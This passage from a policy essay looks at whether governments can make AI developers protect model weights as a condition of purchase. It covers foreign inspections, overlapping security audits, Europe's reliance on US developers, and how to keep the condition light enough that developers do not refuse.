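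Enforcing a contract abroad is difficult. A British or German official has no right to enter an American data centre unless the contract grants one. The developer may resist inspections because each inspector is another person who learns how its defences work. The US government might also object to foreigners inspecting a model it considers strategically important. An independent auditor acceptable to both sides could visit instead and give the ministry a report that leaves out technical details that might help an attacker.

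Extra audits could also duplicate existing ones. The leading developers already pay for SOC 2 and ISO audits, and some for FedRAMP. If ten governments each wrote their own questions about weights, security staff might spend more time answering auditors than improving defences. Governments can largely avoid this by accepting one independent review against the Code's measures. A SOC 2 report on the chatbot could replace that review only if it also covered the research systems.

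Developers might also refuse to sell under a strict condition. Europe has little bargaining power because it relies on a few American companies for the most capable models. Euronews reported in July that the Commission's plan for AI and cybersecurity offered mostly recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with US companies. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* describes concern that the EU's access depends entirely on foreign powers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*, the temporary US export controls made the issue more urgent.

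A refusal would do more harm in some areas than in others. A ministry that lost its preferred chatbot could buy a slightly weaker one, while a cybersecurity agency that lost access to a leading model might miss flaws in its country's networks that attackers with a similar model could find. Governments could make an exception for such uses, but the models needed for them are also the ones whose theft would do the most damage.

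Developers are less likely to refuse if the condition requires little more than they have already promised. A ministry could require the Code's measures for every copy of the model it uses, an independent review of those measures, and prompt notice of any theft. It could exempt models that are less capable than one the public can already download, as the Code does. A small company with a modest model could still bid, and the cost would fall mainly on the developers whose weights are most worth stealing.
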